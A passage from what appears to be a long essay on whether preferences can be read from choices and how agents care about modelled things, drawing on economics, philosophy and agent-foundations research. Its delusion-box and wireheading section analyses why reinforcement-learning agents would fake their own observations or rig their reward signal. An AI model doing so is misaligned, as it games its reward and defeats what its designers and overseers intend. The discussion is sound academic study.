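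Wanting to sound generous can't fully explain the bias, because it sometimes goes the other way. In *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, people bid more money to avoid eating unpleasant foods when they would really have to eat them than when the question was hypothetical. People who aren't facing the food may fail to imagine how much they will want to avoid it. The real bid again seems to be the better guide to what they want, at least while the food is in front of them, but it may not be the better guide to what they want in general.

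### Paying to have fewer options

Someone who maximises a fixed utility function never gains by losing an option, since she could have declined it. Yet people do pay to lose options. In a study published in 2010, the economists Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account that they could pay into for six months before taking a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and the money of those who failed went to charity. Eleven per cent accepted the offer. Smokers who received it, whether or not they accepted, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group.

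These smokers could have given up without risking any money. They evidently expected to want cigarettes in the coming months and wanted to make buying them more expensive. Similarly, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, ran a randomised experiment in which some people could limit their future screen time. Those people cut their phone use substantially. The economists fitted a model to the results and attributed 31 per cent of social media use to self-control problems.

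A defender of revealed preference can accept all this by saying that each preference holds at a particular time. On the day he opens the account, the smoker prefers not to smoke next month, and when next month comes, he prefers to smoke. Each preference shows up in a choice, and the two don't contradict each other. But then whether he cares about giving up has two answers, and we can't tell from his choices which to go by. We might trust the deposit more because he made it calmly and with his whole future in mind, but that reason comes from outside the record of choices.

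### Feeds that learn from clicks

Social media companies apply revealed preference on a large scale. Most rank posts by engagement, meaning how likely a user is to like, share, reply to or linger over each one. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether this ranking gives users what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected, for each user, the first ten posts Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. Each user then saw these posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

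Users rated the political posts picked by Twitter's engagement ranking 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political posts among the newest ones. Across posts of all kinds, they rated the ranking's picks 0.06 standard deviations higher. So the study's evidence that engagement ranking gives people posts they don't want is limited to politics, where the ranking picked angrier posts and posts more hostile to the other side. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranking than with the newest posts first.

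Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that showed each user the ten posts they said they most wanted. This feed contained less anger and partisanship, mainly because it had fewer posts from the user's political opponents and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as before, so people's stated preferences can be as partisan as their clicks.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that the trouble lies partly in which choices the companies count. The researchers asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as caring, tradition and freedom, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. The posts of the accounts people followed matched their stated values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The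 values that the ranking promoted had a slight negative correlation with users' stated values (−0.15). The mismatch was greater for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

Liking, reposting and replying to posts are also choices. Epstein and colleagues found that likes and reposts on X matched the stated values of people in both parties. Replies matched them much less well, and for Democrats they ran slightly against those values. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the engagement recorded, but X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The researchers suggest that people reply to posts they object to and are then shown more of them, but they have not yet tested this causal explanation.

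If that is right, a follower of Samuelson could say that X has misread its users' choices. A man who replies to a post to say that it is false has shown that he prefers contradicting it to leaving it alone, but not that he prefers to see ten more like it, because that was never among his options. Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) thought instead that companies keep measuring engagement because it suits the companies, not because it reflects what users value. Either way, we can defend the theory only by deciding what the man was choosing between, which requires knowing what he thought he was doing.

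### Choice and belief

Philosophers have pressed this point hardest in connection with belief. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave an example in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). An acquaintance invites you to tea, and you choose to go rather than stay at home. If he invites you to choose between tea and cocaine, you stay at home. You have now chosen tea over staying at home and staying at home over tea, which looks as inconsistent as the fruit shopper's choices. But your tastes haven't changed. You stay at home because you have learned something about your host from the offer of cocaine.

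Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, concludes that choices alone never reveal preferences, because choices depend on both preferences and beliefs. Romeo takes poison when he could have lived with Juliet, but it would be absurd to infer that he preferred death to a life with her, because he believed she was dead. The parent who refuses a vaccine she wrongly thinks is dangerous is in the same position. Hausman also points out that people have preferences between things they will never get to choose between. For example, a mother whose child is in surgery prefers that the operation succeed, though she can't choose whether it does.

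In *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2021) accepts that the theory needs beliefs but denies that this refutes it. She argues that we need beliefs only to describe the options. Romeo believed he was choosing between death and life without Juliet, and he chose death. The parent believed she was choosing between giving her child a dangerous injection and not giving it. Once we describe the options as the agent sees them, we can still treat a preference among them as only a pattern of choice. Economists can then keep studying choices without taking a position on how people deliberate or what they feel.

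Thoma's defence works against the charge of incoherence, but it takes away some of the theory's original appeal, because we can't tell what a person believes just from what she buys. The natural way to find out whether a parent thinks the vaccine is dangerous is to ask her, and then we have to trust what she says about her beliefs while distrusting what she says about her wants. Preferences about things outside a person's control raise a further problem. The mother would choose a successful operation if the choice were hers, but that seems to be because she already wants the operation to succeed.

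### Beliefs and desires first

Mentalists take preferences to be states of mind that help to cause choices, as beliefs do. On their view, the parent buys the car seat because she prefers her child's safety to the money, and the purchase is good but fallible evidence of this preference. If the preference were merely her disposition to buy the seat, it could do little to explain why she bought it. Mentalists can value evidence from choices as much as behaviourists do, but they can also use what people say, how long they hesitate and whether they later regret their choices.

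Standard decision theory, as Savage developed it, constructs an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, notes that people often suppose instead that an agent first has probabilities and utilities and ought then to prefer whatever has the highest expected utility. In Savage's theory, the advice to maximise expected utility is close to a definition. If a parent's preferences don't match an expected utility calculation, the probabilities and utilities in it aren't hers, so she hasn't made a mistake.

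One could try to restore the advice by working out her utilities from most of her preferences and then using those utilities to correct the rest. Easwaran doubts that we can always divide her preferences this way. Even if we can, it isn't obvious why the larger group should correct the smaller and not the reverse. He has a similar worry about belief. Many philosophers think beliefs should aim at the truth, but nothing in the standard construction guarantees that the probabilities it derives from preferences match the person's actual confidence.

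So he takes probabilities and utilities as given and builds up the preferences an agent ought to have. He starts with a restricted principle of dominance, which says that an agent should prefer an act that does better whatever happens. He then adds cases in which an agent ought to be indifferent, and combines these with dominance using the rule that if she should prefer A to B and be indifferent between B and C, she should prefer A to C. For example, suppose one gamble on a fair coin pays 5 units of utility on heads and 3 on tails, and a second pays 2 on heads and 4 on tails. Neither does better whatever happens. But since the coin is fair, an agent should be indifferent between the second gamble and a third that pays 4 on heads and 2 on tails. The first gamble pays more than the third on both heads and tails, so she should prefer it to the third, and therefore to the second. This agrees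 with the expected utilities of the first two gambles, which are 4 and 3.

Easwaran shows that with some natural assumptions this procedure generates all the preferences that expected utility theory does. He proves that no later step reverses an earlier one, so he doesn't have to assume that the result is consistent. He doesn't claim to refute the standard approach. His theory is attractive for thinking about caring because it allows an agent's choices to fall short of what she cares about. But it doesn't help us find out what she cares about, because it takes her utilities as given.

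### One pattern of behaviour, opposite concerns

Inferring what a person wants from her behaviour alone is even harder than the difficulty about beliefs suggests. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied this problem for inverse reinforcement learning, a technique by which a computer infers what a person wants from what she does. They show that even an observer who knew what she would do in every possible situation couldn't work out what she wants from her behaviour alone.

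They divide a person into two parts. The reward function, R, gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much she wants it. The planner, p, turns a reward function into behaviour, and it includes all her skills, biases and mistakes. Behaviour is the result of applying the planner to the reward function, p(R). The observer sees the behaviour and has to recover both parts. A parent who always fastens her child's seat belt might have any of these combinations:

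| What she wants | How she turns wants into actions | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| The child safe | Takes the action that best serves her aim | Fastens the belt |
| The child harmed | Takes the action that worst serves her aim | Fastens the belt |
| Nothing | Fastens belts regardless of what she wants | Fastens the belt |

The trick in the middle row is general. For any planner p, define the reversed planner −p as the one that does with each reward function what p would do with its negative. If we now reverse the reward function as well, the two reversals cancel:

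(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

So a rational person who wants R and a perfectly anti-rational person who wants the opposite behave identically in all circumstances. The bottom row also generalises, because a planner that ignores its input and produces the observed behaviour is compatible with every reward function. The same ambiguity applies to the fruit shopper who passes GARP. Afriat's theorem gives a function she could be maximising, but she could equally be minimising its negative.

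These alternatives seem perverse, and the obvious way to exclude them is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Their argument that this doesn't help goes as follows:

1. Any pair that fits the behaviour also gives us the behaviour, since we only have to apply the planner to the reward function. So no such pair can be much simpler than a description of the behaviour itself.
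2. A few extra lines of code turn a description of the behaviour into a perverse pair, such as a person who wants nothing and follows a fixed routine. Another is a perfectly rational person whose only want, in each situation, is to do what she in fact does. Such pairs are therefore about as simple as any that fit.
3. Reversing both a planner and a reward function takes very little code. So whatever the right pair is, its exact opposite is about equally simple.
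4. The right pair is probably a good deal more complex than the perverse ones, because it has to record exactly where and how much the person goes wrong.

They prove the first three steps for any programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. They give examples to support the last step but do not prove it. One example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of a person's planner would have to include the size of that effect for chocolate, for wine and for everything else. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also differ between cultures, and even within one person on different occasions, so behaviour alone can hardly show which choices are mistakes.

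In the parent's case, if simplicity were all we had to go on, we would have as much reason to think she wants her child harmed as to think she wants the child safe. An assistant that acted on the wrong guess would do the worst thing possible by her standards. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier theorem to show that the assistant can't escape this problem by playing safe. Whatever it does, there is some reward function on which its shortfall is at least half the largest possible.

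Nobody believes that parents fasten seat belts out of malice and incompetence. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people interpret behaviour using assumptions they didn't learn from observing it, about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way of pursuing it. They call these normative assumptions, and think we should state them and build them into the inference. Their theorem only rules out inferring what people care about from behaviour and simplicity alone. It leaves open how well we can do with a few good assumptions about human error.

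Researchers often assume that people choose better options more often but make random mistakes. In the usual version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. Suppose a smoker buys cigarettes on 99 mornings out of 100. His odds of buying them are 99 to 1, so under this assumption buying is worth ln 99, or about 4.6 units, more to him than not buying. The more often he gives in, the more he appears to want to smoke. If he has a standing weakness for immediate pleasures, this method overstates how much he wants to smoke, and observing more mornings makes the error worse. Other researchers have built that weakness into the model and estimated it along with the person's preferences. The smoker's deposit would then count as evidence of what he wants, and his morning purchases partly as evidence of his weakness.

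The man's behaviour also fits the view that the deposit was the mistake, made in a fit of guilt by someone who enjoys smoking. We can argue about which view is right by asking whether he makes such deposits again after thinking it over, whether he is glad when they work, and whether he understood the terms. None of this will persuade an observer who refuses every assumption about error, but that observer can't say that the parent cares about her child either.

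We can also look at how a person arrives at a choice. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call his bet. She may want the money, or she may be in love with Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. She wants the money if she called because she worked out from the cards that she would probably win, and she wants to flatter Bob if she called because his confidence convinced her that she would lose. Her action is the same in both cases, but the reasoning behind it differs. To use that difference, we have to know that a particular state of Alice's brain represents her chance of winning.

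## The view that caring is about the world as the agent models it

Some researchers in agent foundations hold that an agent cares about things in its model of the world, and that most of these are latent variables, which the agent never observes directly and has to infer. For example, a parent looking at a baby monitor wants the child in the next room to be asleep and breathing, and she judges from the picture that this is so. Opening the door would give her better evidence, but she would still be inferring the child's condition from what she saw and heard. The things and states her model uses to describe the world, such as children, cots and sleep, make up her ontology. On this view, she wants the child to be safe, and her belief that the child is safe is how she keeps track of that, not the thing she wants.

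The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, illustrates this with his dogs. He can't see them as he writes, but he is confident they are in the kitchen, and because he can't hear them, he thinks they are resting. He concludes that they are reasonably happy, which is one of the things he wants, even though he isn't observing them. He will therefore avoid anything that would give him a false idea of how they are. He doesn't mind watching a film, because he knows its events are made up and doesn't use them to update his beliefs about the dogs.

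### The delusion box

Some agents would choose to see a false picture of the world. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that sits between an agent and its surroundings and can alter everything the agent observes. If the surroundings send the observation oₑ, the agent receives d(oₑ), where d is a program the agent chooses as part of each action. At the start, d leaves observations unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked which of four kinds of agent would change d.

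A reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 with each observation and tries to collect as much reward as it can. It will program the box to report a reward of 1 for ever, and it needn't be certain that the box exists. Let p be the probability it gives to there being a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if there is one and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most pr̄ + (1 − p), even if we generously suppose that the agent would get a perfect reward in a world without a box. So the agent will use the box once

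p > 1/(2 − r̄).

For example, if r̄ is 0.6, it will do so by the time it is about 71 per cent sure, and it can become surer by exploring.

An agent whose goal is to receive certain observations will use the box too, if faking them is quicker than bringing them about. An agent that wants to predict its observations correctly will also use it, since it can feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge will not use the box consistently, because it can't learn about the outside world from observations it fabricates. Ring and Orseau argue for these claims without fully proving them, and conclude that the other three agents have no inherent interest in their environment, "but only in some inner value".

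The parent could turn her monitor into a delusion box by making it replay footage of a peaceful night. Suppose the child gets into trouble one night in ten, and the parent can always fix it if she sees it on the screen. Her utility function could assign 1 to a calm picture and 0 to an alarming one, or it could assign 1 if the child is safe in the morning and 0 otherwise.

| What the parent does | Expected utility if only the picture counts | Expected utility if the child's safety counts |
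|---|---|---|
| Leaves the monitor alone | 0.9 | 1 |
| Replays old footage | 1 | 0.9 |

Hibbard proposed building agents that calculate utility as in the right-hand column. Such an agent first infers a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations, and then works out the utility of that history by averaging over the hidden states the model might be in:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

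Here h is the history, q is the model, and z is a possible sequence of hidden states. The history has to include the agent's actions as well as its observations. The parent knows that she set up the replay, so the calm picture is no longer evidence about the child, and the probability that the child is safe stays at 0.9.

Defining utility on states of the world doesn't by itself prevent self-delusion. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a rigged reward signal is also part of the state of the world, so an agent whose utility function gives 1 to every state in which the signal reads 1 has reason to rig it. Likewise, the parent's screen is as much a part of the world as her child. In the right-hand column, the replay is a bad idea because the utility depends on the child. The model also has to be roughly accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and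 Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of a man who mistakes the pistol on his table for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair.

Hibbard supports his proposal with two worked examples but no general proof. He also acknowledges that designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they don't know what the model will contain. They can only supply descriptions, such as a person's name, address and photograph, and hope that something in the finished model matches them. If nothing does, the agent fails or keeps searching.

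### What a concern points to

The same difficulty arises whenever one agent tries to serve another's concerns. The alignment researcher John Wentworth described it in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He imagines an idealised person who maximises the expected value of u(X), where X is the variables in her model of the world. Nearly all of these are things she infers from light and sound, such as people, trees and cars, rather than raw sense data. She can also care about people she will never meet or think about, because she doesn't have to calculate u in full. To choose well, she only needs to know how u changes with the things her actions affect.

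Wentworth imagines an AI system that tries to learn what someone wants by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it. He therefore ranks that world level with a similar one that has no genocide, though he would much prefer the second. In a few other worlds he sees mass graves, probably in pictures of news broadcasts, and ranks those worlds low. The system concludes that he wants mass killings kept out of the news. It has learned what raises his estimate of how good a world is, when he wanted it to learn what makes a world good.

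He may be unable to reliably rank descriptions of the actions the system could take. He can't foresee all the consequences of an action, and his model of the world may be too inaccurate for his forecasts to be worth much. He may not even have the concepts needed to understand a plan. Someone living centuries ago, for example, could hardly have given a useful opinion on a plan that involved genetic engineering.

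Wentworth thinks the underlying trouble is that we want the things we care about to be real, yet they seem to be defined only within our own models, which may contain things that don't exist. A man who wants other people to be happy wants them actually to be happy, not merely to look happy to him. If he cares about the happiness of ghosts, he wants the ghosts actually to be happy too, even though ghosts don't exist. An assistant that adopts his model will make bad predictions, but one that uses a better model may find no variable in it that matches what he cares about. The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in his, and what "correspond" means.

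A comment on the forum essay *ontological crisis in humans* argues that a person's judgements of value already take the world as their input, because the world produces her model and the model produces her judgements. But this combined process gives the same high score to a world in which the child is safe and to one in which somebody has convincingly deceived the parent about the child's safety. To exclude the second world, we have to say when the parent's model is wrong about the child, which requires already knowing what "the child" refers to.

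The pointers problem is less serious for some concepts than for "ghost". Wentworth observes that trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and that studying one tree tells you something about the others. An alien with a very different picture of the world could notice the pattern and would find it useful. The parent's child is a similar case, since keeping track of her would help anyone predict what happens in the house. Her happiness is harder, because a smile and a fixed grin can look the same from outside. The problem is therefore most serious for concerns whose objects do little to help anyone predict anything, and it does not make all caring about the world suspect.

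### When the model changes

An agent can face this problem on its own, just by learning more. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). His example is an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms aren't fundamental. Atoms may not appear in its new model at all, so it can no longer use its goal to decide which states to prefer.

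The agent could avoid all such crises by having a utility function that depends only on its observations, since it will have the same senses whatever theory it believes. De Blanc rejects this because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those effects. The delusion box problem would also return, because an agent that cares only about its observations may be willing to deceive itself. Caring about modelled things gives an agent a reason to avoid deception, but its goal may lose its meaning if its theory changes.

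De Blanc's solution is to translate states of the new model, O₁, into states of the old model, O₀. If U gives a utility to each state of O₀, and φ translates states of O₁ into states of O₀, then U(φ(s)) gives a utility to each state s of O₁. The translation can be uncertain, so that φ turns a new state into several old states with different probabilities. De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. He therefore looked for a pair of translations, φ and one in the other direction, that would let each model stand in for the other as well as possible. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action will do, and translate the result back, we should get nearly the same prediction as the new model makes. Translated states should also produce nearly the same observations.

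He tried this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. A computer search produced this conversion:

| New position (from the left) | Old position it converts to | Translated utility |
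|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, which seems correct. The conversion also works for goals that come in degrees. If the four old positions had utilities of 0, 10, 20 and 30, the new middle position would have a utility of 0.503 × 10 + 0.496 × 20, or about 15.

De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc and takes too much computation for large models. It also applies only when the models have a finite number of states and the agent's senses and actions stay the same. Even for the corridor, the search reached different answers from different starting points, and he reported the best of ten runs.

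A deeper limitation is that the method matches states by how they behave and look, and ignores what the agent values. Suppose the parent's old model treated a sleeping child and an unconscious one as the same state, and her new model separates them. If the two look alike on the monitor and usually lead to similar events, the method may convert both into the old state "asleep" and give them nearly the same utility. But the parent would say she had only ever wanted the child to be sleeping. A good translation seems to need some idea of why she valued the old state, and neither model's structure contains that.

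People may get by without translating their values into the terms of physics. *ontological crisis in humans* describes a robot that collects loose change around a house. A prankster replaces its everyday model of coins and furniture with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function refers to coins and the new model has none. According to the essay, humans who learn physics don't crash because we keep our everyday model, in which people are basic and have pains and pleasures, and consult physics on particular occasions. A parent who learns that her child is made of particles therefore never has to decide which arrangements of particles count as pain. The essay cautions that this may not keep working if there are ever minds that merge or have many copies.

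### Carrying a concern over to its successor

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky argues that if X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default feel about Y as we did about X. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake, and wanted the world to be warm whether or not they felt it. Physicists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Yudkowsky's view is that heat still exists and we have learned what it consists of, just as a sock is still a sock when we notice that it is woven thread. Someone who despaired that there is no heat, only moving particles, would be making a mistake.

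Sometimes it isn't obvious what the Y is. People who had valued the heat of fires and the heat of chillies as a single thing would find that the two are physically quite different, and might keep valuing both or change their minds about one. A false theory can also get in the way. Physicists once believed that heat was a fluid called caloric. Someone who had concluded that caloric was what made warmth good shouldn't now look for the nearest thing to caloric, which might be electricity. Yudkowsky suggests that she return to her original feeling about warmth and carry that over instead. He suggests the same to someone who thinks that goodness is whatever God commands and then stops believing in God.

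He admits that consistency doesn't require any of this. An agent that stops caring about warmth is consistent, and so is one that comes to value the motion of particles, and neither would want to become the other. His argument is for people who haven't settled the matter, and it relies on their sense that ending up with a utility function that is zero everywhere would be foolish. That sense can't come from the axioms of expected utility, which permit complete indifference. So something other than a demand for coherence explains why the parent goes on caring about her child after learning that the child is made of cells.

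Yet some concepts have no successor. Another comment on *ontological crisis in humans* distinguishes things that aren't fundamental, such as heat, from things that aren't real, and suggests that things that aren't real are much harder to deal with. In *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (Jozdien, 2024), an eighteenth-century altruist wonders whether to eat meat and asks you whether animals have souls. If he is willing to listen, you could explain that "soul" isn't really what he cares about and talk about moral status instead. *Ontological crisis in humans* raises the possibility that much of what we value has no good translation. Evolution assembled our everyday picture of the world haphazardly, and people won't accept a translation that seems arbitrary.

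In a discussion of *which values are stable under ontology*, one contributor argues that nothing is really lost in such cases. If a person valued her faith in God and then lost it, perhaps she valued something that came with the faith, such as a sense of purpose, and can now pursue that directly. Or perhaps she valued having true beliefs and thought her belief in God was one.

That is plausible for some people but not for everyone. Suppose a woman wants her dead father to be happy in heaven, and then becomes certain that there is no heaven. She can honour his memory and may find comfort in doing so, but she didn't want comfort. If her utility function was the sum of one term for her father's happiness and another for everything else, the first term is now the same whatever she does, so it no longer affects how she compares her options. Her preferences are as coherent as before, but the mathematics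 of choice doesn't represent the fact that she has lost something she cared about.

Helping people whose beliefs are false is also hard. A reader of the Arbital essay asks in a comment whether you should bring lemonade to someone who has asked for orange juice when you know there is no orange juice. The answer depends on whether they wanted that taste or just a cold drink, and they may never have had to think about which.

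### Ranking propositions instead of worlds

Abram Demski, another researcher in agent foundations, thinks part of the trouble comes from attaching utility to complete worlds. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), he argues against a view he calls reductive utility, in which a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe and a utility function assigns each world a number. On this view, if the parent cares about her child's happiness, her utility function must include a procedure for finding happy children in a list of particles. Demski finds it hard to believe that anyone has such a function. He thinks it much more likely that people have expectations about propositions, such as "the child is at home".

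Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory of preference along these lines. The agent gives each proposition a probability, P, and a desirability, V, which is the utility it expects on the supposition that the proposition is true. Desirabilities must obey an averaging rule. If A and B can't both be true, then

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose the parent gives a probability of 0.2 to the child being at home and 0.3 to her being at a friend's house, and that these have desirabilities of 10 and 5. Learning that the child is in one place or the other then has a desirability of

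(0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 5) / (0.2 + 0.3) = 3.5 / 0.5 = 7.

We can divide the propositions more finely. The child may be indoors at the friend's house (probability 0.1, desirability 8) or out in the street (probability 0.2, desirability 3.5). Weighted by probability, these desirabilities average to 5, as they should. We could also ask what she is doing in the street and who is with her, and we need never reach a complete description of the world. Under Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms, there is always more detail to add.

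The theory fits the parent's concern well because she can rank "the child is safe" far above "I believe the child is safe". When she learns some biology, she can add propositions about cells to those she already has about children, without redefining her concern in terms of cells. Demski says the theory gives chairs and quarks the same status, because the agent infers both from experience.

In a review published with the essay, the reviewer agrees that ontology is a real problem for utility functions but finds only a hint of a solution in the essay. A full theory, the reviewer says, would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how desirabilities change as it learns. This criticism seems right, since the averaging rule constrains the desirabilities of propositions about children and cells only after the parent has some idea of how children and cells are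 related. The reviewer also mentions infra-Bayesian physicalism, another research programme, which addresses the problem without giving up utility functions but has its own difficulties.

Demski also argues that even a simple utility function can be uncomputable, although people often assume that an agent's utility function must be computable. A utility function is computable if a program can read a description of a world and give its utility to any accuracy we like. Such a program has to stop after reading a finite part of the description, so the unread part can make almost no difference. Suppose you get 10 units of utility for pressing a button on any day you choose, and −10 if you never press it. We can describe a world by writing 0 for each day without a press and 1 for the day of the press. A program that looks for the 1 will find it in 0001, but if you never press the button, the program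 will read zeros forever and never give an answer, so this utility function is not computable.

An agent that reasons about propositions can calculate its expected utility from p, the probability that it will ever press the button, without evaluating the whole infinite sequence. Its expected utility is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. Suppose it initially assigns a probability of 1/4 to never pressing the button and 3/4 × 1/2ⁿ to pressing it on day n. After n days without pressing the button, the probability that it will ever press it is 3/(3 + 2ⁿ).

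| Days without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.43 | −1.4 |
| 3 | 0.27 | −4.5 |

Each figure takes a moment to work out. In practice, as Demski notes, the agent would press the button at once.

The reviewer objects that this works only because the probabilities are convenient. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random at the beginning of time, and the button gets pressed on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. We can calculate the chance of a press on any given day by running programs for that many steps. But the chance that the button is ever pressed is the chance that a random program eventually stops. This number is Chaitin's constant, and no algorithm can compute it to arbitrary accuracy, so the agent's expected utility is uncomputable too. The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs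 uncomputable utilities.

The objection shows that moving from worlds to propositions doesn't guarantee that an agent can do the calculations. It doesn't affect Demski's more basic point that we can define an agent's preferences without complete worlds. In a reply to comments, Demski admits that he made the opposing view somewhat more extreme than necessary, and says that computability was one of his several points.

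Demski prefers a looser theory, logical induction, in which an agent may revise its expectations in any way that others can't too easily exploit. He concedes that if there is some benefit in waiting, such an agent might put off pressing the button forever while always believing that it will eventually press it. Similarly, a parent might always believe that she will book her child's vaccination, but never do it. Her beliefs and preferences could still be coherent by this standard every day of her life.

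### Agents that must have a model

We have assumed that agents have models of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that they may not need them, because an agent can react directly to the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that one broad class of agents must have them.

Their agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states. It can see the full state, it can get from any state to any other, and the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given result never changes. The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n steps or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

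Richens and colleagues showed that we can work out the environment's probabilities from such an agent's choices. Suppose a robot's key opens a stiff lock on seven tries in ten. We give the robot ten tries and let it pursue either of two goals, that the lock opens more than r times or that it opens at most r times. If r is 6, the chance of more than six successes is 65 per cent, so a perfectly competent robot pursues the first goal. If r is 7, the chance of more than seven is only 38 per cent, and it pursues the second. From the point at which it switches, we can tell that the lock opens about seven times in ten. Generally, if P is the true probability of some result, the error in our estimate is at most

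√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a perfect agent and an even chance of the result, this comes to 0.1 with goals of up to 51 steps and 0.01 with goals of up to 5,001 steps. The researchers also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the average error was still low and fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

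The theorem does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues proved that even if such an agent is perfect, its actions may give an observer no information about the environment's probabilities. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see everything in its environment. Their setting therefore has no latent variables of the kind Wentworth is concerned with, and the researchers say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about them. The theorem doesn't cover the parent with her monitor, because she can't see the child's condition.

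Within its limits, the result supports the view that capable agents have models for their concerns to be about, but it isn't evidence that they have the concerns. The theorem shows only that the information is present in the agent's pattern of choices, not that the agent uses it to plan. The goals also come from outside the agent. An agent that meets the definition would be about as good at putting the child in danger as at keeping her safe, depending on which it was told to do, and the same model would serve for both.

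## The view that an agent can care coherently without ranking everything

The completeness axiom requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or to be indifferent between them. Some philosophers and decision theorists deny that caring coherently requires this. Suppose a mother can afford to send only one of her two children on a summer course. She may neither prefer to send one over the other nor be indifferent, because she cares a great deal about both and has no fixed rate for trading one child's gain against the other's. Her concern for each child is still clear. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, maintain that preferences like hers are ubiquitous in ordinary life and that orthodox decision theory provides no guidance for people who have them.

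### The small-improvement test

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, give the example of someone who could become a lawyer or a poet. Law pays better, poetry would be more fulfilling, and she prefers neither career to the other. We can test whether she is indifferent by adding a dollar to the lawyer's salary. She prefers law with the extra dollar to law without it, so if she had been indifferent between law and poetry, transitivity would require her to prefer law with the extra dollar to poetry. But she still prefers neither. She therefore wasn't indifferent, and decision theorists say she has a preferential gap. The philosopher Joseph Raz called this insensitivity to small improvements the "mark of incommensurability".

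Raz concluded that neither option in such a pair is better and that they aren't equal either, so we can't compare them. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks we can, because two careers may be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. They disagree about value, but on either view neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds in the preference relation.

One could object that the woman has a complete ranking but hasn't worked it out yet. A reader of the forum post *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) similarly argues that any agent with limited precision will have small gaps in its ranking, and that it would do better by its own standards if it could represent its values more precisely. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, replies that some agents may have gaps because they haven't bothered to find the right ranking, but for others there may be no right ranking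 to find.

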